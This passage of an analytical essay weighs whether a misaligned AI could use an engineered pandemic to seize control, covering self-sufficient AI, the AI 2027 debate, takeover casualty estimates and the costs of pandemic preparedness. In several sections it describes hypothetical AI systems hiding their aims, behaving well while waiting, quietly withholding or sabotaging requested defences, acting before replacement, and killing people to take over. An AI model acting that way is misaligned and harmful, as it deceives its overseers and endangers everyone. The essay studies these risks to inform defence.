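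None of this gives us the probability that a pandemic would lead to a takeover. Kokotajlo chose his cases because the conquerors succeeded, so they can't tell us how often people in similar positions failed. Suppose that 200 epidemics struck societies with an armed rival nearby and that ten ended in conquest, while another ten conquests took place without an epidemic. Someone who studied only the conquests would find disease in half of them, but an epidemic would have led to conquest just 5% of the time. (The numbers are invented, because nobody has made the full list.)

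Kokotajlo denies that he picked the successes out of many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. But other Spanish expeditions failed or made slow progress against people who had no more immunity to smallpox than the Aztecs did. Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland ever reached Mexico. The Spaniards took about twenty years to conquer northern Yucatán, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

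Every conquest in the table was also regional. Cortés and Pizarro could draw on Spain and its colonies while disease ravaged their enemies. In a worldwide pandemic, an attacker might have no such base unless it could protect one from the disease.

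## Whether an AI system could take control after a pandemic

An AI system would have better protection from a pandemic than Cortés had, because a disease can't infect a computer. It would not need a vaccine, including one that nobody had tested in a real outbreak. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is therefore the actor most likely to avoid the limits that usually stop a pandemic from giving anyone control.

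An AI system might also care little about losing some copies of itself. In his interview with Patel, Shulman argues that developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so an aim that survives training probably doesn't depend on keeping any particular copy running. Shulman also thinks AI would be very good at watching a conquered population, which would otherwise take many loyal people. But it would do this mostly through phones and cameras, which work only while somebody keeps the electricity on.

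The main constraint is that AI systems depend on people to run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make the chips. Without those workers, AI systems would stop when the power failed, whereas a small human group that lost its workers could still farm by hand. Large data centres are also easy to find, and Shulman expects AI systems to be most vulnerable early on, while they still depend on a few of them.

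### What an AI system would need to survive alone

Self-sufficient AI means AI systems that can power, repair and extend their own hardware without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes testing for this by asking whether the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To pass, AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings. They would then have to replace worn-out chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto them. Eventually they would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran out, and protect their equipment from dangers such as solar storms. Cotra says today's systems clearly can't do all this. She adds in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that ability alone would not be enough.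 If AI could in principle run a power station but people still did the repairs, the AI systems might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid after those people died.

Chips would need constant replacement. AI Impacts estimates that AI processors last about five to seven years, so systems running on 6 million of them would need roughly a million new ones a year to stay the same size.

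Shulman describes a possible shortcut he calls a seed, a small industrial base, perhaps in a remote place, with flexible machines that could make the tools to make more tools and so gradually rebuild an economy. It could be much less efficient than today's factories, as long as it produced parts faster than they wore out. If a fifth of its equipment wore out each year, a seed that made new equipment equal to 25% of its stock each year would be about 2.7 times as large after twenty years, while one that made only 15% would shrink to about a third of its original size. Shulman calls a working seed "a very extreme technological demand", because with current technology the base would have to be very large.

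Writers on AI forums have similarly argued that an AI system can't both kill everyone and rule afterwards unless it has machines that work without people. They usually add that ordinary robots and factories would be hard to hide, so people could attack them before they were finished. Some focus more on microscopic or partly biological machines, which might multiply without large factories. Cotra also considers this possible. But nobody has built such machines, and Shulman prefers to discuss scenarios that need less new technology.

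### How far off it is

Cotra debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robotics for years, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might come within five. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10%. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

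Cotra and Lee agree that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, so a robot that needs a factory repair every week would be a poor replacement. He mentions a company whose pavement delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited it six years earlier. It has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

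The number of robots matters as well as their quality. The table shows when the total would reach various levels if makers produced 10,000 in the first year and none ever broke.

| Robots needed | If output doubles every year | If output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7th year | 5th year |
| 10 million | 10th year | 6th year |
| 100 million | 14th year | 8th year |

Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, which is compatible with her ten-year forecast if robots become good enough soon. Lee thinks it would need 100 million or a billion, and expects reaching that number to take ten to twenty years from a working prototype.

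Chip factories are another difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems might work out the rest by trial and error. That could well happen, but AI would also have to learn what workers know in mining, transport and the many other industries that supply a chip factory.

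Recent complaints from industry also suggest that AI still depends heavily on people and scarce equipment. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* reports that Google's head of AI infrastructure, asked whether labour, chips or power was the worst bottleneck for its new data centres, said all three were major. Forward Future's *The Bottleneck Migrates* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that the supply chain may limit AI progress more than the models do. These are limits on growth, so they don't show how many people it takes to keep the existing machines running. Cotra would like somebody to count them, and she guesses there are tens of millions, an estimate Lee agreed with.

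In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she points out that if all the people left any major industry today, its output would fall to zero. Her forecast therefore describes a change that has not happened anywhere yet, and it assumes AI will first speed up its own development, while Lee's is based on how slowly earlier machines spread. Both forecasts put self-sufficient AI in the future, so a pandemic released today would leave AI systems without the human labour they need.

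### A release before AI is self-sufficient

AI Impacts compares a release at this stage to a murder-suicide. An AI system might believe that it could run the whole supply chain after everyone had died, but its survival would depend on skills it had never used. To be certain that it had those skills, it would have to practise making chips and maintaining a grid, which people would notice more easily than hidden intentions.

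This last point is weaker than it looks, because if companies automate chip factories and power stations for profit, AI systems will get practice running them openly, without arousing suspicion. A commenter also objects that the argument overlooks obvious ways for an AI system to reduce its problems.

One of these would be to live off what people left behind. A pandemic would leave chips, solar panels and machinery undamaged, so AI systems, like human survivors, would have a grace period. Forum writers disagree about whether a few robots could use it to build more robots from salvaged parts. The sceptics expect each new robot to be less precise than the one that built it, and think working chips would run out before the robots could make new ones. Nobody has tried this, so an AI system that relied on it would be taking a huge risk.

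A pandemic might instead leave enough people to do the work. Suppose the AI systems need 30 million workers. A disease that killed 90% of humanity would leave 820 million people, but only 3 million of the original 30 million workers. The AI systems would have to retrain other survivors and persuade or force them to work, even though those survivors would be looking for food and might well know who had killed their families. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to win over all the necessary specialists even in normal times, because they live all over the world.

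If AI needed only a few thousand people, coercing them would be much easier. Cotra therefore wants to know how quickly the number of people needed is falling, and whether they would need special skills or could simply follow instructions. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do, possibly a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks AI would need far more than a thousand people, because somebody has to be at each mine and each broken cable, and he hopes they would refuse to obey.

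An AI system might still release a disease too early. Shulman suggests that some systems could prefer to act before a newer model replaces them or somebody discovers what they want. A system with no long-term aims would have no reason to care whether it survived. John Clark Levin, who writes about AI forecasting, says in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into something like confusion or a malicious role. He expects some of this to persist in more capable systems. Such a system would not hold back just because a calculation showed that an attack was foolish.

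An early release could cause a global catastrophe, which could become existential if it led to extinction or unrecoverable collapse. But it would be a poor way for AI systems to take control, because they would probably stop running while many people were still alive.

### The dispute over AI 2027

A self-sufficient AI could release a pathogen without destroying its own workforce. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an AI that becomes self-sufficient first. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls both the American and Chinese economies, and its robots cover the countryside with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it kills most people with biological weapons because they are too much in its way. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines, so even the isolated groups that would normally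 keep the species going die.

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, mainly objects that one side in the scenario becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay much as they are now. Yet in the same scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps in people's buildings.

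He estimates what such measures might do to an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest help for the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, a figure typical of measles, the new number is

15 ÷ (4 × 3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.8

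An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The calculation assumes that the measures work as well together as they do separately, and that almost everyone has them. If half of all infections would happen in places without them, each patient would still infect about eight people. Buterin admits that these measures would not cover mirror life or tiny armed drones, though he doubts that either could produce a sudden, clean victory.

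He argues that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from attacking. If it expects to get 90% of what it wants by leaving people alone, and nothing if an attack goes wrong, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. He doesn't claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed.

In comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo accepts that reality would probably be messier than his story, which he and his co-authors kept short and simple. But he thinks people would still lose the messier war, because the AI would have a better strategy and a stronger position. A country that protected its power grid from hackers and its citizens from disease would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. If he is right, a failed attack would set the AI back much less than Buterin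 supposes. For example, if the AI would still get 80% of what it wanted after a failed attack, it should attack whenever its chance of a clean victory is above 50%.

Kokotajlo's other objection is that people would be relying on misaligned AI systems to build the defences. By that stage in the story, the leading companies have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and all the best AI systems are misaligned. If people asked these systems for protection against disease, the systems could delay it or supply a version that didn't work. Buterin had partly anticipated this. His argument requires that the hostile AI doesn't control everyone's local security, can't disable all their defences at once by hacking, and hasn't persuaded people that they need no defences. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, and is more hopeful than most experts about the other two.

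Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied to Kokotajlo that an AI would run some risk of getting caught if it withheld defences. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising ways to protect people, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had not listed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop.

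Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the evidence. He pointed out that AI companies today don't do everything that outside experts recommend to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, yet the public doesn't conclude that they are plotting something. An AI could likewise work hard on many impressive defences and neglect the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison depended on how many people were applying pressure. A few charities might not influence a company, but the American government and most of civil society together probably would, and a company's staff have at least that much power over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that it would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

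So Davidson's test could work, but only for a company already suspicious enough to run it, and he doubts the company in the story would make that much effort. The test would also work much better while human experts can still judge the answers. If AI is far ahead of them in biology, they may not know what is missing from the list.

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with trustworthy AI could prepare effective defences, but fears that a six-month delay would leave it too far behind the hostile AI. Davidson thinks six months would not be too long, because building robots and factories on the necessary scale takes years. Finnveden adds that several competing AI systems would not make people safe if all of them were misaligned, because they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would side with people in return for a reward. Finnveden thinks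 people probably wouldn't offer enough.

Buterin seems right that a pandemic would not reliably kill everyone, and Kokotajlo largely concedes this. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one group of AI systems would already control the economy, the armed forces and the research laboratories. If it did, people would have lost most of their power before anyone fell ill.

### Whether it would need a pandemic

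This raises the strong objection that an AI that can survive without people will probably control so many machines that it has no use for a pandemic. Shulman describes a possible takeover in which hostile AI systems wait while people build robots for them, until one day a largely automated army disobeys an order. Cotra similarly says that by the time people have become a hindrance in producing AI, every country would rely on automated armed forces and taking over would be trivial.

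But the point Cotra describes comes well after AI first becomes able to survive alone. In between, AI systems might have enough robots to keep themselves going but not enough to defeat the world's armies. A pandemic would be most useful to them then, since it would weaken their opponents without cutting off their own supplies. This period might be short, because systems that can build their own robots could keep building more. The AI systems would also have good reasons to wait until it ended, as every month would make them stronger and an attack might fail. They might not be able to wait if people had started to discover what they were doing, or if a rival AI was about to overtake them.

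Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reaches a compatible conclusion in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (late 2025). He thinks weaker AI systems are more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning any other way. They might also kill people after a partial victory, to remove anyone who could still threaten them. But killing fewer people might help them keep human allies while they still needed them.

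The objection therefore makes a pandemic unlikely in scenarios where AI is strongest, and a weak AI system would have reason to avoid one because it would still need human labour. The remaining risk comes from a middle period of unknown length, and from the chance that an AI system makes a mistake or doesn't care about the consequences.

### How many people might die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, an average of about half the people then alive will die, and humans have roughly a 25% chance of going extinct. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that 25% to industrial growth after the takeover, rather than to weapons. This growth might boil the oceans or use up the land that people live on. The takeover itself contributes about 5 points, and AI systems that have human deaths as a goal contribute about 4. He thinks people have a decent chance of surviving because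 keeping them alive would take few of the AI systems' resources, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough.

Levin replied in 2026 that the outcome is more likely to be extreme in one direction or the other. He thinks there is a 63% chance that very advanced AI will kill less than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it will kill everyone or leave only a few survivors under total control. That leaves 8% for everything in between. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average. His figures lead to this result if the last two groups are the takeovers and those in the middle kill half of humanity:

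(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

He argues that people would fight back if AI systems threatened their survival, so the AI systems would either lose or exterminate them. He also thinks defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and drugs, and then far more people die. His other comparison is with air crashes, which rarely kill about half the passengers.

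The hospital example is a good reason to expect a sharp rise in deaths, but it isn't enough reason to expect extinction. Passengers on an aeroplane hit the ground together, whereas a disease might never reach some isolated communities. The Black Death's toll in Europe was the kind of intermediate result that Levin considers unusual. His argument applies better to an AI that keeps attacking after the pandemic.

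Both men stress how speculative this is, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. A takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because the AI systems might use the future for aims that nobody valued.

### When someone else releases the disease

AI systems might also gain power from a pandemic they did not start. Suppose a terrorist group or a state releases a disease that kills hundreds of millions of people, and weakened governments hand more and more of their work to AI. Nobody seems to have studied how a catastrophe would affect such delegation, so the argument has to start from what people might do in normal times.

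In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would run huge numbers of copies, let them take part in major decisions and eventually put them in charge of robots and weapons. If these systems were hostile, they would mostly behave well and wait. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical process that eventually kills everyone, though nobody intends harm. Businesses let AI handle their correspondence because customers prefer it, then professionals buy robots because they can't compete without them.

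A pandemic could speed up the transfer of work and decisions to AI systems. If workers were dead or afraid to leave home, governments would badly want machines that could deliver food and keep the water running. English landlords paid higher wages after the Black Death, but a modern employer might buy robots instead. Ministries that had lost experienced officials might let AI allocate medicines or direct the police. People are also less likely to insist on slow safety tests when waiting could mean going hungry.

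A worse pandemic would not necessarily lead to more delegation to AI. The disease would also keep people away from chip factories, power stations and building sites, and a country without reliable electricity can't run many data centres. Governments would probably turn to AI most after a pandemic that caused a severe shortage of workers but left industry mostly intact. They might also turn against AI, especially if they learned that the attackers had used it to make the pathogen.

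This route doesn't require self-sufficient AI, because people would willingly keep the machines running. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work. The AI systems also wouldn't need to have planned anything before the outbreak. They would only have to be misaligned and in charge of enough essential services that nobody could safely switch them off. If they did what they were told, whoever gave the instructions would gain the power, which could also be dangerous.

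Most governments gave up their emergency powers after COVID-19, since parliaments, courts and voters could still take them back. Taking work back from AI could be harder. A government can end a state of emergency quickly, but it would need years to train new engineers and officials if the old ones had died and nobody had replaced them.

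## What this means for pandemic preparedness

A government worried about a deliberate release has to decide how much to spend on pandemic preparedness, when the same money could pay for hospitals or protection against other dangers, and which measures to buy. Someone can think the world should spend far more on preparedness without believing that a pandemic could kill everyone. People who agree on the budget may still disagree about whether to spend it on masks or refuges.

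### The cost of saving a year of life

Health economists often compare measures by what it costs to give one person an extra year of healthy life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for protection against biological attacks. They started from a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and that this would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Allowing for upkeep, they put the price of a century of such protection at about $250 billion. The cost per year of life saved is then

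*C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the cost, *N* is the number of attacks or disasters expected in a century, *L* is the years of life lost in each, and *R* is the share of the risk that the spending removes.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" assumes that better health systems would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone aiming at extinction would probably have planned for medical treatment. For extinction, it sets *L*, the years of life lost, at about 10¹⁶, which is roughly a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years. Nobody knows *N*, the number of such events to expect in a century, so the paper makes three rough estimates, one from the 2008 Oxford survey, one from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, and one from the chance of an accident or misuse in research on dangerous pathogens.

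| What the money prevents | Expected number per century | Cost per year of life | Cost with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that kill 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million | Not estimated |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Extinction, from past wars and attacks | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |
| Extinction, from research risks | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |

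Discounting gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. At an annual rate of 5%, a year of life a century from now counts for less than 1% as much as one today, so benefits to people born in the distant future get almost no weight.

Without discounting, preventing extinction looks at least a hundred times more cost-effective than preventing smaller attacks. With discounting, only the survey-based estimate is below $100,000 per year of healthy life, roughly the most that rich countries consider reasonable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that in that case basic health care would be a better use of money under their other two methods. They also want more research before anyone commits large sums, because the evidence is so unreliable.

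The undiscounted figures depend heavily on the assumption that humanity has a very long future. In the toy model that gives humanity an expected future of only six centuries, the cost based on the survey rises from a few dollars or less to between about $200 and $8,300. That is still cheap, but the other two methods give costs between $30,000 and $2.6 million in that model. The 1% reduction in risk is a guess too. If the true figure were 0.01%, every cost estimate for extinction in the table would be a hundred times higher.

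A bigger gap is that the comparison jumps from attacks that kill 100,000 people to extinction, leaving out the pandemics most people have in mind when they argue for preparedness, which kill tens or hundreds of millions. The formula can be applied to these too. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. If we treat that as the chance per century and assume 82 million deaths, with 50 years of life lost per death, reducing this risk by 20% costs about $7,600 per year of life saved. Reducing it by 1% costs about $152,000 per year. So even someone who gives no weight to future generations might think this a bargain, provided that ordinary health systems would be useful against an engineered disease.

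### A case that ignores future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments shouldn't base their policy on the value of future generations. A government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for permanent underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

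The test values lives by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million in 2021, with $7 million at the low end of its range.

Shulman and Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points during the decade. On average that would save about 181,500 American lives. With the lowest value for each life and a high discount rate of 7%, the benefit to the United States is

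181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the measures pass the test even if we ignore benefits to people born later. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Even this modest-sounding claim relies on Ord's estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is, which sceptics reject.

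Assessing pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons together also makes it hard to tell whether the pandemic measures are worth their cost. Those measures account for about $300 billion of the listed total of roughly $320 billion. If most of the reduction in risk came from the much cheaper work on AI and nuclear weapons, the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the pandemic measures would fail one on their own.

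A separate argument for the pandemic measures is more convincing because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. A 2020 estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the chance is around 1% a year. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. They would therefore have to remove nearly a fifth of the risk to break even. But the $16 trillion estimate was based on 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million.

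### How much extinction and takeover add

This argument justifies a good deal of spending whether or not a pandemic could end humanity's prospects. How much more to spend still depends partly on whether it could.

Suppose a programme has a 1% chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill at least 1% of humanity. Based on Clancy's figures from the tournament, such a pandemic would have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction if the superforecasters are right and a 3.9% chance if the specialists are. For simplicity, assume that it kills exactly 1% of people if it doesn't kill everyone.

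| Average benefit of the programme | If 0.2% cause extinction | If 3.9% do |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved among people now alive | 1 million | 4 million |
| Chance of preventing extinction | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The forecasters' estimates imply long-term benefits that differ about twentyfold (bottom row), but the number of living people saved differs only fourfold, because on the lower estimate most deaths occur in pandemics that humanity survives. The forecasters' disagreement therefore matters less to people who care only about the present generation.

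A pandemic could also ruin the future by helping someone take over the world. Let *e* be the chance that the pandemic causes extinction, and *t* the amount by which it raises the chance of a takeover as bad as extinction. If we ignore unrecoverable collapse, the long-term benefit of preparedness is proportional to *e* + *t*, so including takeover risk doubles that benefit when *t* equals *e*.

| Added chance of takeover | *e* + *t*, if *e* is 0.2% | *e* + *t*, if *e* is 3.9% | Difference |
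|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 3.9% | 20-fold |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.4% | 4.1% | 10-fold |
| 1 percentage point | 1.2% | 4.9% | 4-fold |
| 3.9 percentage points | 4.1% | 7.8% | 2-fold |

Takeover therefore matters most to people who think extinction is very unlikely. One extra takeover for every 500 such pandemics would double the long-term benefit of preventing these pandemics if the superforecasters are right, compared with about one for every 26 if the specialists are right. A takeover that destroyed only half of humanity's future would have to be twice as likely to have the same effect.

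Nobody has measured *t*. There are good reasons to think a pandemic seldom gives anyone control, but "seldom" could mean one time in 50 or one in 5,000, and those would lead to very different budgets. Any estimate of *t* should exclude takeovers that would have happened anyway.

The example also assumes that the programme prevents the pandemic altogether. A programme that only halved the deaths might not halve the chance of takeover, because frightened governments could still give up power to a ruler or to AI systems.

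### Which measures help with which danger

Preparedness can reduce deaths, help survivors keep or rebuild civilisation, and make a threat to release a disease less frightening. Few measures do all three well. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has tested these measures in a pandemic of this severity.

| Measure | Deaths | Recovery | Threats and takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Large reduction if people have it early | Keeps some services running | Reduces the harm an attacker can threaten |
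| Cleaner indoor air | Large reduction for airborne disease | Lets people work together | Reduces the harm an attacker can threaten |
| Early detection | Large reduction if governments act on it | Gives time to protect workers | Makes a secret release less effective |
| Vaccines | Large reduction, but late | Let normal life resume | Break an attacker's monopoly on a cure |
| Protection of essential workers | Prevents deaths from failed services | Large benefit | Helps a government hold out |
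| Refuges | Very small reduction | Preserve people and skills | Little effect |
| DNA synthesis screening | Prevents some attacks | No effect after a release | No effect on actors who already have a pathogen |

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and look for dangerous sequences in the orders. Screening may be among the cheapest measures because it can prevent a pandemic from starting. It is more likely to stop a small group than a state with its own laboratories, and it does not protect against natural disease.

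Refuges would do little for the billions of people outside them, but they could prevent human extinction if everything else failed. Remote islands already provide some of this protection, so a new refuge would add the most if it could survive something the islands could not, such as a long loss of imports.

Protecting essential workers takes the same masks and filters as protecting everyone, but the people who run power stations, waterworks and food supplies get them first. This approach also requires plans to house those workers and persuade them to come to work. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest an inexpensive experiment in which a government offers a bounty to people or companies that avoid influenza for a year while still doing essential jobs. The results would show, before a deadly pandemic, which precautions people can live with.

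Preparedness can change whether a government should yield to a threat. In the earlier example, yielding caused 30 units of harm and refusing added 40 on average, so the government did better to yield. If masks and clean air cut the harm of the pandemic from 100 units to 70, refusing adds only 28 on average, and the government does better to refuse.

Protecting only one country could make things worse, because its rivals might suspect it of planning a release. This is a reason to share equipment and vaccines widely, to be open about stockpiles, and not to judge a national programme only by how well it protects that nation.

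### Snyder-Beattie's plan to buy time

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 cost-effectiveness model, later ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy. *The Four Pillars* sets out his plan for surviving a pandemic if prevention fails. The plan consists of protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and vaccines or drugs developed after the disease appears. The first three are meant to keep people alive and industry running until scientists can produce the fourth. They don't depend on predicting the disease in advance, because any pathogen has to get into the body to do harm.

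He favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters. A typical one lets through less than 1% of particles, costs under $50, works for six months before it needs a new filter and can be stored for at least ten years. If two people each wear one, about 0.01% of the particles one person breathes out should reach the other. Studies he cites suggest that 12 to 45 million American workers would need protection to keep essential services going. He thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million masks by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million.

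That price is optimistic, because it works out at under $17 a mask and he puts the current range at $20 to $80. Some manufacturers outside the United States, though, claim to make them for less than $5. Even at $50 each, 30 million masks would cost $1.5 billion, a small amount for a national government.

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so the second part of the plan is to make buildings safe. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could help. Vapours that disinfect the air might too, although Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of their safety and effectiveness. His goal is a guide that would let a randomly chosen group of people convert a building within two weeks, using materials to hand, so that it blocks at least 99.9% of the germs outside. Nobody has shown that this can be done, and he expects developing and testing the guide to cost $5 million to $10 million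 a year.

The third part is to find any new disease at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so someone has to notice the disease when roughly 0.1% of people have had it. Reading all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater could make this possible, because it doesn't require knowing what to look for. Snyder-Beattie thinks initial programmes could do this for less than $100 million a year, while Shulman and Thornley cite $10.4 billion a year for a system covering the whole United States. These estimates are hard to compare because "early detection" can mean anything from a few sampling sites to a national network.

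In a 2025 interview with Snyder-Beattie about the plan, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours objected that masks had not stopped COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie replied that there had been too few good masks, and that a deadlier disease would give people a much stronger reason to wear them. This is plausible for a disease that kills most of the people it infects, but less reassuring for one that kills 5%, which could cause hundreds of millions of deaths while many people still chose to risk going without a mask.

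Wiblin said that Snyder-Beattie's team believes the plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. Like other estimates of this kind, this one hasn't been tested in a trial. The plan is also weaker against mirror life, because masks might not be enough for people working outdoors in a contaminated environment. But its main components are cheap, and most would be useful in an ordinary pandemic, so a government doesn't need to accept the estimate to justify buying them.

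### Preparedness as deterrence

In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a report led by Steph Guerra on AI and biological weapons. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, it recommends nine measures to limit access to dangerous information and materials, watch for signs of misuse and deter attacks. The report treats public health preparedness as part of deterrence, because an attack on a well-prepared population achieves less.

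Guerra told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI's biological abilities "have not yet been crossed", and that safeguards need to reinforce one another. Some of these safeguards would restrict openly available biological data. To avoid slowing medical research, she suggests tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most open to misuse.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly concludes that no single measure can close the gaps. It recommends that AI companies and the American government exchange more information. Developers need to know about biological threats to build good safeguards, and officials need access to advanced models to understand what those models can do.

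Strategists usually distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which persuades attackers that an attack won't work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that both are increasingly insufficient as more people gain access to powerful biotechnology. It proposes making society resilient enough to deter attacks. In practice this overlaps with denial, since a country that keeps functioning during an attack denies the attackers much of what they wanted.

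How well preparedness deters an attack depends on the attacker. A state that wants to cripple a rival has little reason to take the risk if the rival would recover in weeks. Someone who wants everyone dead doesn't fear punishment, but might still give up if success looked impossible. Someone who would be satisfied with a few thousand deaths might carry on regardless. Preparedness also can't deter an accident. Snyder-Beattie hopes that good defences would make biological weapons less attractive to hostile AI systems too. Such deterrence seems most likely to help while those systems still depend on people, or are too weak to be confident of winning by other means.

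Defences also have to be known to attackers to deter them. A government's secret stockpiles may save just as many lives after a release as publicly known ones, but they won't discourage anyone from attacking.

### What the world spends now

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that American spending on biodefence rose from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, not adjusted for inflation. It also cites an estimate from April 2024 that the world spends about $130 billion a year preventing and limiting outbreaks.

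Little of this addresses the worst cases. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the same article, once estimated that only about $1 billion a year goes towards reducing catastrophic biological risks, after adjusting for how useful each kind of spending is. In his interview, Snyder-Beattie guessed that fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies that would cover the most extreme scenarios.

Some of the proposals are cheap compared with these totals. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, calculated that stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over twenty years, or $2.5 billion a year. That is about 2% of the world's current spending on outbreaks. The American budget for 2026 includes money to develop a national detection system, the Biothreat Radar.

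Supporting treaties costs even less. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017, the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and a budget of less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had over 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. A larger staff for the biological weapons unit would cost so little that even a modest benefit would justify it, although it could not force a state to give up a secret programme.

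### Whether other problems should come first

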